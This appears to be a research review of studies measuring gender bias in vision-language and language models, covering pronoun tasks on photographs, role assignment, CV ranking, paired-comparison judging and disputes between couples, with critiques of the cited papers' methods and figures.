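| OpenCLIP (larger training set) | 41% (−26) | 47% (+32) | 49% (−30) |
| BLIP-2 | 61% (−28) | 56% (+28) | – |
| PaliGemma | 44% (+1) | 36% (−26) | – |

Darur and colleagues conclude that VisoGender probably overstated CLIP's bias and understated OpenCLIP's, but their evidence is thin. Each difference rests on 115 photographs per gender and has a margin of error of about 12 points, so a change from −37 to −33 means little. Even with help, the models were still wrong more often than right, except for CLIP with the red circle and BLIP-2. The paper also reports the larger OpenCLIP's result with text as −32, but the model's accuracies of 63% for men and 31% for women give +32, which means its bias reversed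 rather than increased.

The scoring method seems to matter as much as the help. Without help, BLIP-2 was 28 points better on women in this experiment, but 9 points better on men in Hall and colleagues' results for the same mixed photographs. Its overall accuracy was nearly the same in both, at 61% and 60%. Hall and colleagues compared the probabilities of "his" and "her" as the next word, while Darur and colleagues compared the probabilities of whole captions.

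In another experiment, which comes closer to role assignment, they gave CLIP just the name of a job, such as "doctor", and measured whether the name matched the man or the woman in the photograph better. CLIP picked the right person 77% of the time when the professional was a man, but only 63% of the time when the professional was a woman. Men held the job in half of the photographs, but CLIP matched the job to the man in 57% of them. CLIP therefore favoured men in this test, although it had favoured women in the one on pronouns.

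### Newer models on the same photographs

In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) ran VisoGender on six later models, using 138 of its one-person photographs and 256 of its two-person photographs. They measured how many more errors each model made for one gender than for the other.

| Model | One person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 2.9 points more for women | 8.9 points more for women |
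| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 27.5 points more for women | 45.4 points more for women |
| Idefics3 | 1.5 points more for women | 8.1 points more for women |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 13.0 points more for men | 35.9 points more for men |
| InternVL3.5 | 4.4 points more for women | 3.4 points more for women |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.9 points more for men | 3.6 points more for men |

The difference was larger with two people in five of the six models. This supports the claim that bias is larger in pairs, though the harder task may again explain much of the increase, and the two-person results combine same-gender and mixed pairs. There is less support for the claim of hidden bias, because the difference had the same direction with one person as with two in every model, and the two models with the most bias in pairs also had the most with one person.

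In the two newest models, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, adding a second person made almost no difference. With 69 single-person photographs per gender, one wrong answer changes the result by 1.4 points, so the differences for these two models amount to two or three photographs. The large increases in older models may therefore have come more from their difficulty interpreting two-person scenes than from any general effect of pairing.

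Changing the task can affect the measured gender gap as much as adding a second person. When Phi-3.5-vision chose pronouns for people who were alone, its error rate was 13 points higher for men than for women. When it captioned other photographs of one person, the difference was 0.1 points. The pronoun task offered only "his" or "her", but a caption could avoid gender by saying "a person", and Xiang and colleagues counted such captions as correct.

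In their main experiment, they showed the model up to eight examples with the correct pronoun, sometimes all of men and sometimes all of women, before asking about a photograph of one person. The examples usually pulled the model towards the gender they showed. After eight examples of women, MiniCPM-o 2.6 went from making 27.5 points more errors for women to making 27.2 points more for men. That swing of about 55 points is more than twice the largest increase any of the six models showed when a second person was in the picture.

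## Are language models more biased when choosing between two people at work?

Language models tend to follow stereotypes when they divide work between a man and a woman, but most favour the woman when they choose the better of two job applicants, whatever the job. Both tasks involve two people, so the task seems to matter at least as much as the number of people. A few experiments also tested models on one person at a time and found less bias, but they changed the form of the answer too, which could explain the difference.

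### Julia, Ben and the wedding workshop

In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024; later version in *PNAS*, 2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test for language models. They suspected that training had taught models to reject openly sexist statements without removing the stereotypes behind them.

In their word test, a model gets a shuffled list of 14 words, seven about home and seven about work, and must write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each one. The score is

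(home words given to Julia ÷ all words given to Julia) + (work words given to Ben ÷ all words given to Ben) − 1.

The score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that the model linked neither person to either topic. In a version about school subjects, GPT-4 gave "girl" five humanities and two sciences, and "boy" two humanities and five sciences. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. This equals an association gap of 43 percentage points, because "girl" got five of the seven humanities and two of the seven sciences.

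The score and the association gap can differ if one person gets more words than the other. In the paper's example, Julia gets three of the seven home words and Ben gets six of the seven work words. Bai and colleagues give the score as 0.29, which is the association gap, but their formula gives 3/4 + 6/10 − 1, or 0.35.

The decision test is closer to a real request. In one scenario, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple running two workshops, one on weddings and one on management, and assigns each of them one to lead. In other scenarios, two relatives choose between a science class and a humanities class, or one of two colleagues leads while the other supports. The result is the share of decisions that follow the stereotype, so 50% means no bias. Since each person gets a different role, a result of 86% corresponds to an association gap of 72 points (86 minus 14).

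Bai and colleagues ran both tests on eight models and 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. These are the main results for work and study:

| Model | Word score, home and work | Man leads the work-related workshop | Man takes the science class | Man leads the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.76 | 86% | 76% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.12 | 72% | 84% | 62% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.95 | 76% | 70% | 66% |
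| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.88 | 84% | 70% | 70% |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.11 | 80% | 43% | 58% |
| LLaMA2Chat-7B | 0.01 | 62% | 52% | 74% |
| LLaMA2Chat-13B | 0.00 | 72% | 70% | 60% |
| LLaMA2Chat-70B | 0.04 | 63% | 68% | 52% |

Each percentage comes from about 50 answers and has a margin of error of 10 to 14 points, so many of them, taken alone, could be due to chance. But 23 of the 24 lean towards the stereotype. The two tests also gave different results for some models. LLaMA2Chat-13B sorted the words without any apparent bias, yet it gave the man the work-related workshop 72% of the time.

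The results depend heavily on the scenario. GPT-4 made the man the leader in 60% of the decisions in the table, but in 52% with one alternative scenario and 26% with another. In a pilot a few months earlier, it had chosen the man nearly every time. A single figure for GPT-4's bias about leadership would therefore mean little.

It is also unclear which step introduces the bias. In one answer, GPT-4 recommended Jason as head of a project and Sandra as his supporter, citing his dominance and her "submissive and obedient qualities". GPT-4 had invented those qualities when it wrote the profiles. The recommendation was reasonable given those profiles, and the bias lay in the descriptions. A single-person test might have found this bias if GPT-4 also describes Sandra as submissive when it writes about her alone.

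### One profile and a yes or no

Bai and colleagues designed the decision test around comparisons because research on people, including Kurdi and colleagues' review, suggested comparisons would reveal more bias. To check this, they had GPT-4 write a profile of only one person, then answer yes or no to one suggestion, such as having Ben lead a workshop on home.

The reported averages cover all 21 stereotypes. In the table, "unfavourable" tasks are those the stereotype assigns to the marginalized group. For gender, that group is women, and one unfavourable task is the workshop on home.

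| Who the profile describes | Yes to an unfavourable task | Yes to a favourable task |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the marginalized group | 85% | 97% |
| Member of the other group | 59% | 93% |
| Difference | 26 points | 4 points |

Bai and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is less likely to make biased decisions when it isn't comparing two people, though it is not perfectly unbiased. The bias for unfavourable tasks was still large, at 26 points, with GPT-4 far more willing to give these tasks to someone from the marginalized group. It also agreed slightly more often to give favourable tasks to someone from that group than to someone from the other group.

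The closest two-person figure comes from a related experiment in the same paper, in which GPT-4 did the word test and made a two-person decision in one prompt. The published regression statistics imply that about 70% of those 617 decisions followed the stereotype, a gap of 41 points. In the yes-or-no version, the gap is 26 points for unfavourable tasks and −4 for favourable ones, an average of 11.

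A drop from 41 points to 11 looks like strong evidence that comparison brings out bias. But in the yes-or-no version, GPT-4 could approve everyone for everything, and for favourable tasks it nearly did. With two people, it had to give each of them one task. How much that requirement alone enlarges the gap depends on how separate judgments turn into a choice:

- Suppose GPT-4 chooses between the two possible arrangements in proportion to how often it would approve both halves. That is 0.85 × 0.93, or 0.79, for the stereotyped arrangement, and 0.59 × 0.97, or 0.57, for the reverse. It would then follow the stereotype 58% of the time, a gap of 16 points.
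- Suppose instead that it thinks only about who gets the unfavourable task. Approving exactly one of the two people would happen 44% of the time, so the formula for mixed pairs turns the 26-point difference into a gap of about 59 points.

The observed 41 points lie between these two. Having to choose could therefore explain less than half of the gap or all of it, and the experiment can't separate the effect of having to choose from the effect of adding a second person.

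The yes-or-no version still involved a second person, because its prompt began with the word test. GPT-4 had to sort 14 words between Ben and Julia before it wrote about one of them, and it may have answered the later question to match earlier choices such as writing "Julia" after "wedding". In the two-person version, decisions were correlated with the word scores. According to the regression, GPT-4 followed the stereotype in about 61% of decisions after an unbiased word test and 81% after a completely stereotyped one.

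For gender, the paper's text quotes two of the yes-or-no results, both about female students. GPT-4 said yes to science for 91% of them and to humanities for 100%. Bai and colleagues call this a noticeable improvement on the two-person version, in which the man got the science class 76% of the time. But measuring a gender gap requires comparing these figures with those for male students. If GPT-4 also recommended science to 91% of male students and humanities to all of them, its answers would show no gender bias.

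The paper also includes a test that involves only one person. GPT-4 made 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision about people whose gender was stated, and answered yes for 90.3% of women and 89.5% of men. This measures whether it favours one gender overall, so stereotypes about particular roles could cancel out. GPT-4 also did almost perfectly on BBQ, whose questions involve two people, so it could look unbiased with two people as well if the test gave it a way to avoid choosing.

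### Sorting students into teams

The strongest recent evidence of stereotyped role assignment comes from the software-team experiment by Entezami and colleagues. In one version, the models saw only the students' names. In others, they also saw each student's year of study or a list of skills. Some lists fitted core development and interface design equally well.

The table shows how many times higher a man's odds were than a woman's of joining core development instead of interface design.

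| What the model saw | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 8 | More than 100 | 20 |
| Name and year of study | 5 | 25 | 14 |
| Name and skills that fit both teams | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

Information about skills removed most of the effect, which fits the idea from the human hiring experiment that people use gender in place of a missing record. The models placed 99.2% of students in one of the two teams that suited their skills, but gender still influenced which of the two they joined. The odds of joining core development were 2.8 times as high for a man as for a woman with the same skills, so if she had a 50% chance, he would have a 74% chance.

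As with the manager and the assistant, this pattern appears only across many placements, because either team is a sensible choice for any one student.

No model was given a single student to place, and the limit of seven students per team could have magnified a weak preference. If a model rated every man as very slightly better suited to core development than every woman, and filled the team from the top of that list, all seven places would go to men. The same model might place men and women almost equally if it considered one student at a time. The very large odds ratios for names alone could have arisen this way, so they don't show how strongly the models link gender to programming.

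The missing condition would be easy to add because the student descriptions already exist. A model could assign each student to a team in a separate session, with no limit on team size, and then divide the whole class under a limit. A third version, with the whole class in the prompt but no limit, would show how much of any increase in bias comes from the limit.

### Choosing the better candidate

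All 22 models that Rozado tested favoured women when choosing between two CVs. The preference was statistically significant in every one of the 70 professions except carpenter, so it looks like a general preference for women rather than a stereotype about particular jobs. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the share of women chosen from 56.9% to 58.9%.

Rozado's study seems to offer good evidence of hidden bias. In the published version, he argues that rating CVs one at a time may hide biases that are more likely to appear in a direct comparison. When the models rated CVs separately, women averaged 8.65 out of 10 and men 8.61. No single model showed a statistically significant difference in these ratings, but all 22 did when they had to choose between two candidates.

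But part of that contrast could come from the answer format. The 0.04-point gap is 0.09 standard deviations. If the rating differences followed a bell curve and each model always chose the candidate it had rated higher, the models would choose the woman about 54% of the time, which is roughly half of the lean toward women that Rozado observed. The ratings may also understate the preference, because they averaged around 8.6 out of 10, so many pairs of candidates probably received the same score.

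Rozado deliberately used CVs of similar quality, so the models had little else to base a choice on. They chose the first candidate in the prompt 63.5% of the time, so the order of the CVs mattered about twice as much as gender. When one candidate's name came with pronouns, such as "she/her" or "he/him", the models chose that candidate 53.0% of the time. All of these effects might be smaller if the candidates clearly differed in quality, though Rozado points out that candidates on final shortlists in real hiring are often close in quality.

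Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRE*, also compared separate scoring with direct comparison, testing five models on real CVs from ten fields. In the direct comparison, a model ranked a man's CV and a woman's CV against a job description. *FAIRE* reports average ranks, which can be converted to the share of pairs in which the woman came first.

| Model | Woman ranked first |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% |
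| Llama 3.3 70B | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% |

GPT-4o isn't in the table because its published average ranks for men and women can't both be right. With two candidates, they must add up to 3 unless the model allows ties, but GPT-4o's add up to 2.65.

These preferences look much larger than the differences in the separate scores. GPT-4o-mini's scores for human resources jobs, for example, fell by 0.52 points when the CV indicated a man and by 0.34 when it indicated a woman, a difference of 0.18. In agriculture, Claude 3.5 Haiku's scores for women and men differed by 0.02. But scores and ranks have different units, so this comparison has the same weakness as Rozado's. Wen and colleagues also used a different job description for the ranking, one that combined five jobs.

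The direction of the results is harder to explain. Both Claude models ranked men higher here, but both were among the 22 models that favoured women in Rozado's study. Both studies put a man and a woman side by side, so the presence of a second person can't explain the disagreement. The choice of CVs is a more likely cause. Wen and colleagues ranked pairs based on different original CVs, and they don't mention swapping the genders in their description of the method. If the men's CVs were better, or came first more often, a model could rank men higher without gender bias.

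### One CV at a time in 2026

Two recent studies in which models rated CVs separately did find consistent gender differences, but in opposite directions. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) converted 60 CVs to the standard Japanese format, gave each one 12 male and 12 female names, and had five models rate them in Japanese. Women scored 0.16 points higher than men on a ten-point scale, about four times the difference Rozado found when CVs were rated separately. The effect was largest for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant difference.

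The difference was 0.22 standard deviations of the ratings. By the same rough calculation as before, a model that always chose the higher-rated candidate would choose the woman about 59% of the time, slightly more than the 56.9% in Rozado's pairs. A single-person test can therefore detect a lean of this size, but the comparison doesn't show that pairing has no effect, because the studies used different models, languages and CVs.

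Hoffstedde and colleagues also varied the job. The advantage for women was smallest for nurses (0.17 standard deviations) and largest for secretaries (0.26), with doctors and finance managers in between. Nursing and secretarial work are both stereotypically female jobs, so these results show little sign that the models matched gender to the role.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues had five models estimate a salary for each of 2,484 CVs. Every model gave the men's versions higher estimates, by 1% to 3%, whether the prompt told it to act as a regular recruiter or a senior expert. GPT-4o-mini estimated $899 more for men on average, although it favored women for hiring in Rozado's study.

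However, the CVs differed in more than gender. The men's versions used words such as "decisive" and "technical lead", while the women's used words such as "empathetic" and "people manager". When Keita and colleagues gave both versions of 300 CVs the same wording, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. The men's wording raised the estimate in every case. Some models therefore show a salary gap due to gender alone, but it is smaller than the headline result.

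Biernat's theory of shifting standards predicts that people's stereotypes show more clearly in salaries than in subjective ratings, and the contrast between the two studies is similar. No study has tested this explanation by having the same models give both ratings and salaries for the same CVs. Still, the results make it hard to argue that single-person tests are simply less sensitive, because changing what the model estimates can reverse the direction of the bias without adding another candidate.

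### Why a direct comparison can go wrong

Research on language models as judges gives a reason to distrust some results from paired comparisons. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested how well models identify the better of two texts. In one condition, a model saw both texts and chose one. In the other, it scored each text separately, and the text with the higher score counted as its choice.

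They used two collections of text pairs in which people had already marked the better text. One contained ordinary chatbot answers, and the other contained misleading pairs, in which the worse text looked impressive but didn't follow the instructions. The table shows how often four of the models agreed with the human judgment. It includes PREPAIR, the remedy Jeong and colleagues propose.

| Model | Misleading pairs: separate | Misleading pairs: together | Misleading pairs: PREPAIR | Ordinary pairs: separate | Ordinary pairs: together | Ordinary pairs: PREPAIR |
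|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 54% | 52% | 61% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 68% | 78% | 62% | 67% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 81% | 55% | 68% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 86% | 52% | 69% | 70% |

On misleading pairs, every model did worse when given both texts. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the superficially attractive text was leading it to the wrong answer. For GPT-4o, the difference was only 2 points, which suggests stronger models may be less vulnerable.

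With ordinary pairs, direct comparison worked better than separate scoring. Ties may explain part of this, because a tie counted as a possible judgment for these texts and separate scores on a coarse scale can easily match by accident. But seeing an alternative can also help a model notice a real difference in quality, so a choice between two texts isn't just a distorted version of two separate scores.

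Jeong and colleagues then examined 100 wrong choices where the model's output included an explanation. In 64 of them, the model correctly described the weaknesses of one text and then chose that text anyway.

PREPAIR builds on this by having the model first analyse each text in a separate prompt, without seeing the other. The model then receives both texts and both analyses, and chooses between the texts. On the misleading pairs, this raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across six models (the paper's figure of 24.48% is the average relative improvement). Telling a model to discuss each text in turn while it could see both helped less. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 69% with that instruction and 78% with PREPAIR, so most of the benefit came from keeping the texts apart.

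None of these experiments involved gender, but a candidate's name could act like a bad answer's impressive style, since both are easy to compare and irrelevant to the task. The models Rozado tested responded to several such features, including position and pronouns. The CVs they compared were nearly tied, though, so there was usually no right answer for gender to override.

Applying PREPAIR to those CVs would show whether the lean towards women comes from reading the candidates together. If analysing them separately first brought the share of women chosen down from 57% to nearly 50%, the direct comparison would be the likely cause. If the share stayed at 57%, the cause could be the forced choice or a bias already present in the separate analyses. Hiding the names during the analysis and restoring them for the choice would distinguish the two.

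## What do language models assume about couples and families?

When a married man and woman disagree, language models tend to side with the woman, even after the two swap positions. They do so on topics from childcare to money, so the tendency seems more general than the stereotyped roles in the Julia and Ben workshop decision. Research from 2026 finds a similar tendency in newer models' relationship advice and shows that testing only mixed-gender couples can miss part of gender's effect.

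### "Who is right?"

Levy, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, asked 13 models to settle 29 marital disagreements about childcare, cooking, sex, chores, friends, kids, money and the general household. For example, one spouse wants to save money and the other wants a new car. In another disagreement, one spouse wants the option to work, but the other insists that they stay at home with the kids.

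Only the names indicate gender. The researchers used ten women's names, such as Emma, ten men's names, such as Noah, and ten gender-neutral names, such as Robin. Three kinds of name in two positions give nine kinds of couple, including same-gender ones. The researchers used 20 pairs of names for each kind of couple in each disagreement, for a total of 5,220 prompts.

In each prompt, the researchers asked "Who is right?" and told the model to select one of the two. If a model didn't choose, they reworded the question, for example by describing someone who would win a million dollars for the right answer. The results therefore don't show how often a model would decline to take sides if allowed to.

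An answer counts as −1 if the model picks the first spouse named and as 1 if it picks the second. S(a,b) is the average when a comes first and b second, and the bias in favour of a is

B(a,b) = S(b,a) − S(a,b).

Suppose a model picks the first spouse 70% of the time, whoever it is. S is −0.4 in both orders, so B is zero. If the model instead picks the woman 80% of the time when she comes first and 40% when she comes second, S averages −0.6 and −0.2, and B is 0.4. Across both orders, the model picks her 60% of the time. In general, the woman's share is 50% plus a quarter of B. Swapping the names also swaps who wants to save and who wants the car, so B cancels out the merits of the two positions as well as their order.

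GPT-4o scored 0.386, which means it sided with the woman about 60% of the time. The older text-davinci-002 had the highest score, 1.269 (about 82%), and Llama 2 70B had the lowest (55%). All 13 models favoured women over people with gender-neutral names, and people with gender-neutral names over men.

The gender-neutral names complicate this ranking. When Levy and colleagues asked ten of the models to classify these names, nine labelled most of them male. If the models had simply treated Moss and Onyx as men, those names should have done about as well as Henry and Jack, but they did better. Something other than gender, such as how common a name is, may therefore affect the choice.

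When a couple is two women or two men, gender can't determine which spouse a model favours. Some models still favoured a spouse based on who was named first, which Levy and colleagues describe as an ordering bias. However, swapping two women's names doesn't change what the first spouse wants, so these models may have preferred one spouse's argument rather than a position in the sentence. Either way, same-gender couples provide a baseline, and the results for mixed couples differ from it in opposite directions depending on where the woman's name appears.

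The study has no single-person condition, so it shows bias in pairs, but not that a pair is needed to see it.

### The same models with one person

*GenderBench* (Pikuliak, 2025) tested 12 models on these marital disputes and on other tests of gender bias, and put every result on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference between men and women in the disputes ranged from 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.63 for Gemma 2 27B. In yes-or-no decisions about one person, such as whether a landlord should accept a tenant, no model scored above 0.08.

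Having more than one person in the prompt was evidently not enough to produce a large bias, although that contrast seems to favour two-person tests. The same models also scored at most 0.10 when they ranked CVs from several men and women. Unlike the CVs, a disagreement over whether to save or spend gave the models almost nothing on which to base a judgement.

Another single-person result is weaker evidence against gender bias than it seems. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) had 14 models rate how likable people seemed from short profiles. Six profiles averaged 4.22 out of 7 in their original form and 4.21 after the researchers swapped every person's gender. But half the original profiles described men and half described women, so both averages cover three men and three women, and a general preference for women would cancel out.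 The researchers also tested a profile of "Alex Wilson" by changing only the pronouns. Alex scored 5.39 as a man and 5.28 as a woman. The difference wasn't significant, but this test used only one profile.

### Who counts as a couple?

Some assumptions about couples have no single-person version. Sancheti, An and Rudinger (2024), in *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction*, asked three models to read film dialogues and choose the speakers' relationship from 13 types, such as spouses, siblings or colleagues. They then replaced only the speakers' names. For the gender comparison, they used 271 dialogues between a man and a woman in which nothing but the names obviously revealed the speakers' genders.

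The main measure was recall, the share of romantic dialogues that a model labels as romantic. Recall was lower when both names were of the same gender. With Llama 2 7B, it was lowest for two men. The share of that model's romantic labels that were correct hardly changed with the names, so it applied the label less often to same-gender pairs but was no worse at distinguishing couples from colleagues.

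Screenwriters wrote all these lines for a man and a woman, and real same-gender couples may talk differently. But swapping the man's and woman's names had little effect, so a mismatch between a name and a way of speaking probably doesn't explain the result. The gap was also smaller for Asian names, which Llama 2 7B could barely tell apart by gender.

Sancheti and colleagues also replaced one speaker's name with "X". With names common among White Americans, Llama 2 7B recognized 69% of the romantic dialogues when the visible name was a woman's and 64% when it was a man's. This would suggest that the model recognizes romance more often between two women than between a man and a woman, but it did so less often when both names were visible.

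This is hidden bias in the strict sense, because the effect of one person's gender depends on the other's. The result doesn't show that bias is generally larger in pairs, since there is no comparable figure for one person. The three models are also old and not very good at the task. With both names hidden, Llama 2 13B recognized only 30% of the romantic dialogues and Mistral 7B 20%.

### Advice for the partner who behaved badly

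Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,298 scenarios for *Harsher on Male?*, the largest recent study of relationship advice. In each, the narrator has mistreated someone and asks for an opinion, and the model doesn't have to choose between two people. In one scenario, the narrator keeps bees with a partner and has put the money meant for the bees' winter sugar toward something else.

Language models drafted each scenario with placeholders instead of genders, and other models checked the drafts for gender cues. The researchers then made two versions of each. In the scenarios about intimate relationships, one version begins "I am a man" and mentions a girlfriend, while the other begins "I am a woman" and mentions a boyfriend. In those about public conflicts, such as a colleague taking credit for someone's work, only the narrator's gender is stated.

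Ten models answered each version separately and in their own words. Gemini 3 Pro then judged the answers on six measures, including whether they put the full blame on the narrator. The table shows the full-blame rate for six of the models.

| Model | Intimate: man | Intimate: woman | Public: man | Public: woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90% | 68% | 78% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 63% | 80% | 70% |
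| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 67% | 61% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85% | 61% | 71% | 66% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 77% | 39% | 71% | 68% |
| Kimi-2.5 | 96% | 88% | 84% | 83% |

Across all ten models, the average gap was 23 points in intimate conflicts and 6 points in public ones. The models also gave men more condemnation and instruction, and women more empathy. The pattern doesn't seem to come from the judge. When GPT-5.4 replaced Gemini as judge, the direction of the gap was the same in 97.5% of comparisons. Three people who compared 200 pairs of answers without being told the narrator's gender usually agreed with Gemini.

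A forced choice can't explain these gaps, since the models could blame everyone equally. The intimate versions change both the narrator's and the partner's gender, so a model may judge men more harshly, or it may be more protective of girlfriends than of boyfriends. In the public versions, the 6-point gap must come from the narrator's gender. Subtracting it from the 23-point gap in the intimate versions wouldn't give the effect of the partner's gender, because the two sets describe different behaviour.

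Si and colleagues could easily use the placeholders to make the missing comparison, by rerunning the intimate scenarios with "my partner" in place of "my girlfriend" or "my boyfriend". If the gap stayed at 23 points, a prompt that stated only one person's gender would have been enough to find it.

An analysis in *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of models that flatter their users, suggests something similar. When judging disputes from the online forum Reddit, models seemed to find users at fault too often when posts contained "girlfriend" or "wife", and not often enough when they contained "husband". Most people who write about a wife or girlfriend are probably men.

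### One story, four couples

*Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (Prama, Fudolig and colleagues, 2026) includes the same-gender couples that Si and colleagues left out. The researchers rewrote 475 Reddit posts, in which someone describes being treated badly by a partner, for all four combinations of genders. Four models then classified each version as describing intimate partner violence or not, with psychological and economic harm included in the definition. The table shows how often three of the models classified the posts as describing such violence.

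| Victim and perpetrator | Grok 3 | OpenAI's model | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, mistreated by a man | 19.7% | 16.2% | 31.1% |
| Man, mistreated by a woman | 16.4% | 12.2% | 30.6% |
| Woman, mistreated by a woman | 16.1% | 14.8% | 40.1% |
| Man, mistreated by a man | 19.9% | 17.1% | 36.3% |

(Gemini 3's published figures for two women and two men are identical on all ten questions, which suggests an error, so the table omits it.)

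Grok's judgments depended on the perpetrator's gender and hardly at all on the victim's. It found violence in about 20% of the stories when they described a man's behaviour and 16% of the same stories when they described a woman's. A prompt that stated only the perpetrator's gender could have revealed this difference.

Llama 4 behaved quite differently. Changing the perpetrator from a man to a woman lowered the rate by 6 points if the victim was a man and raised it by 9 points if the victim was a woman. These effects cancel out in mixed couples, where the difference was only half a point, so a test of mixed couples alone could suggest that gender didn't affect the model's answer. Even in mixed couples, gender made a difference on another question. Llama 4 attributed an intent to gain power and control to 32% of the men who mistreated women, but to 22% of the women who mistreated men.

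Prama and colleagues had no expert judgments of the posts, so in each comparison the higher rate could reflect false alarms or the lower rate could reflect missed abuse. Either way, a man seeking help faces the same practical problem, because three of the four models were least likely to call his story violence if his partner was a woman, and Grok's rate in that case was within a point of its lowest.

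### Custody and housework

Parenting is also difficult to test, because a mother and a father in a realistic story usually differ in more than their names. In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) described a Czech couple's divorce to four models and asked how to divide the children's time. The parents were Adam and Eve in one version and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other. They added one of nine failings, such as heavy drinking, to either parent and ran each prompt 20 times.

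These are some of GPT-5 nano's results, as the average share of time for the parent with the failing:

| Failing | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy drinking | 28% | 32% | 19% | 28% |
| Violence against the other parent | 2% | 22% | 15% | 5% |
| Controlling the children's contacts | 40% | 47% | 43% | 44% |

Eve got more time than Adam in all three cases. But Eve and Parent2 also took the parental leave, earned less and came second in the text. In the heavy drinking case, Parent2 led Parent1 by 9 points, more than Eve led Adam, so the names don't explain Eve's lead there. In the violence case, the names reversed the result, since Parent1 kept more time than Parent2 but Adam kept far less than Eve. The size of this reversal is uncertain because the answers varied widely from run to run, and Harašta and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

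Models also associate women with housework, but whether the association appears depends on the prompt. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) reports that eight models linked cooking and playing with children to women when asked directly, in line with surveys of real households. When the models wrote stories about the same tasks, the protagonist tended to be a man. DALL-E 3 also defaults to one gender, but to women.

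Prompts about only one person can also produce the stereotype. *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025), which tested South Asian identities in ten languages, had models write to-do lists for people of a given religion, gender and family status. Lists for Hindu and Muslim women featured words such as "clean" and "chore", especially if the women were married or had children. In longer family stories, *Insidious by Design* (2026) found fathers who were stoic and smelled of engine oil, and mothers who cried, embraced people and explained how everyone felt.

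### Stereotype, overcorrection or fair reading?

Siding with women could be reasonable if the men in these disputes were behaving coercively. Levy and colleagues drew on a World Health Organization questionnaire on women's health and domestic violence, and labelled 16 of their 29 disagreements "traditional". In these, the first spouse takes the position usually associated with a husband, such as watching TV while the other wants help with the dishes. Models tended to side with the second spouse, regardless of the spouses' names.

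Levy and colleagues interpret this as a reversal of traditional stereotypes, but it may only mean that the second spouse had the better case. Most people would side with someone who doesn't want sex with a drunk partner. That judgment needs no assumption about gender, but it can't explain why the models favoured women after the names were swapped.

For a fair reading to explain that preference, the same demand would have to be more serious when it comes from a man. That is plausible for some topics. These are the shares of answers that sided with the woman:

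| Topic | Average of 13 models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Friends | 71% | 77% |
| Childcare | 67% | 64% |
| Kids | 66% | 73% |
| Chores | 66% | 58% |
| Sex | 62% | 52% |
| General household | 61% | 50% |
| Money | 59% | 52% |
| Cooking | 59% | 50% |

Three of the four disagreements about kids concern whether or when to have a child, and the woman arguably deserves more say because she would go through the pregnancy. In one of the three disagreements about friends, one spouse wants the other to stay at home, which may sound more threatening from a husband. These differences could explain much of GPT-4o's lean toward the woman, since it was close to neutral on money. But the average model still sided with the woman 59% of the time on money matters such as saving or buying a car, where her gender gives her no better claim.

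Levy and colleagues also report that most models leaned less towards women in the traditional disagreements than in the others, which would count against coercion as the explanation. But the score they give text-davinci-002 for the traditional disagreements, 0.675, conflicts with its scores by topic, which imply at least 1.09. If the figures for the other disagreements are right, the overall scores imply that about half the models leaned more towards women in the traditional ones.

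The advice study provides a better test because it grades behaviour by severity. If models were harsher on men because men's violence is more dangerous, the gap should grow with severity, but it tended to shrink. Models did rate minor violence as riskier when a man committed it, but the gap in full blame was smaller for minor violence (19 points) than for invading a partner's privacy (26 points).

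Levy and colleagues found that, among OpenAI's older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had explicit safety training, leaned towards women less than text-davinci-002 did. This is the opposite of what overcorrection would produce, where training models not to demean women teaches them to favour women. They conclude that safety training can reduce the bias. However, when the two text-davinci models are left out, models with reported safety training sided with women about 62% of the time, and those without it about 61%.

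Levy and colleagues also tested nine models on 80 new disagreements written by GPT-4. The safety-trained models averaged 64% and the others 60%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, all safety-trained, had the three strongest leans. Si and colleagues found that later training often made versions of the Qwen3 model harsher on men. Training may therefore strengthen the lean in some models, but text-davinci-002 had a very large one without any reported safety training.

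A flattering stereotype probably explains more. Psychologists call people's tendency to credit women with more good qualities the "women are wonderful" effect, and *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) applies the term to models' verdicts on personal disputes. Levy and colleagues suggest that models treat relationships as a female domain, which would also fit the GENRES stories, where women more often resolved conflicts between couples and relatives. If so, the lean should be weaker outside the home, as it was in Si and colleagues' public conflicts, although those prompts also left out the other person's gender.

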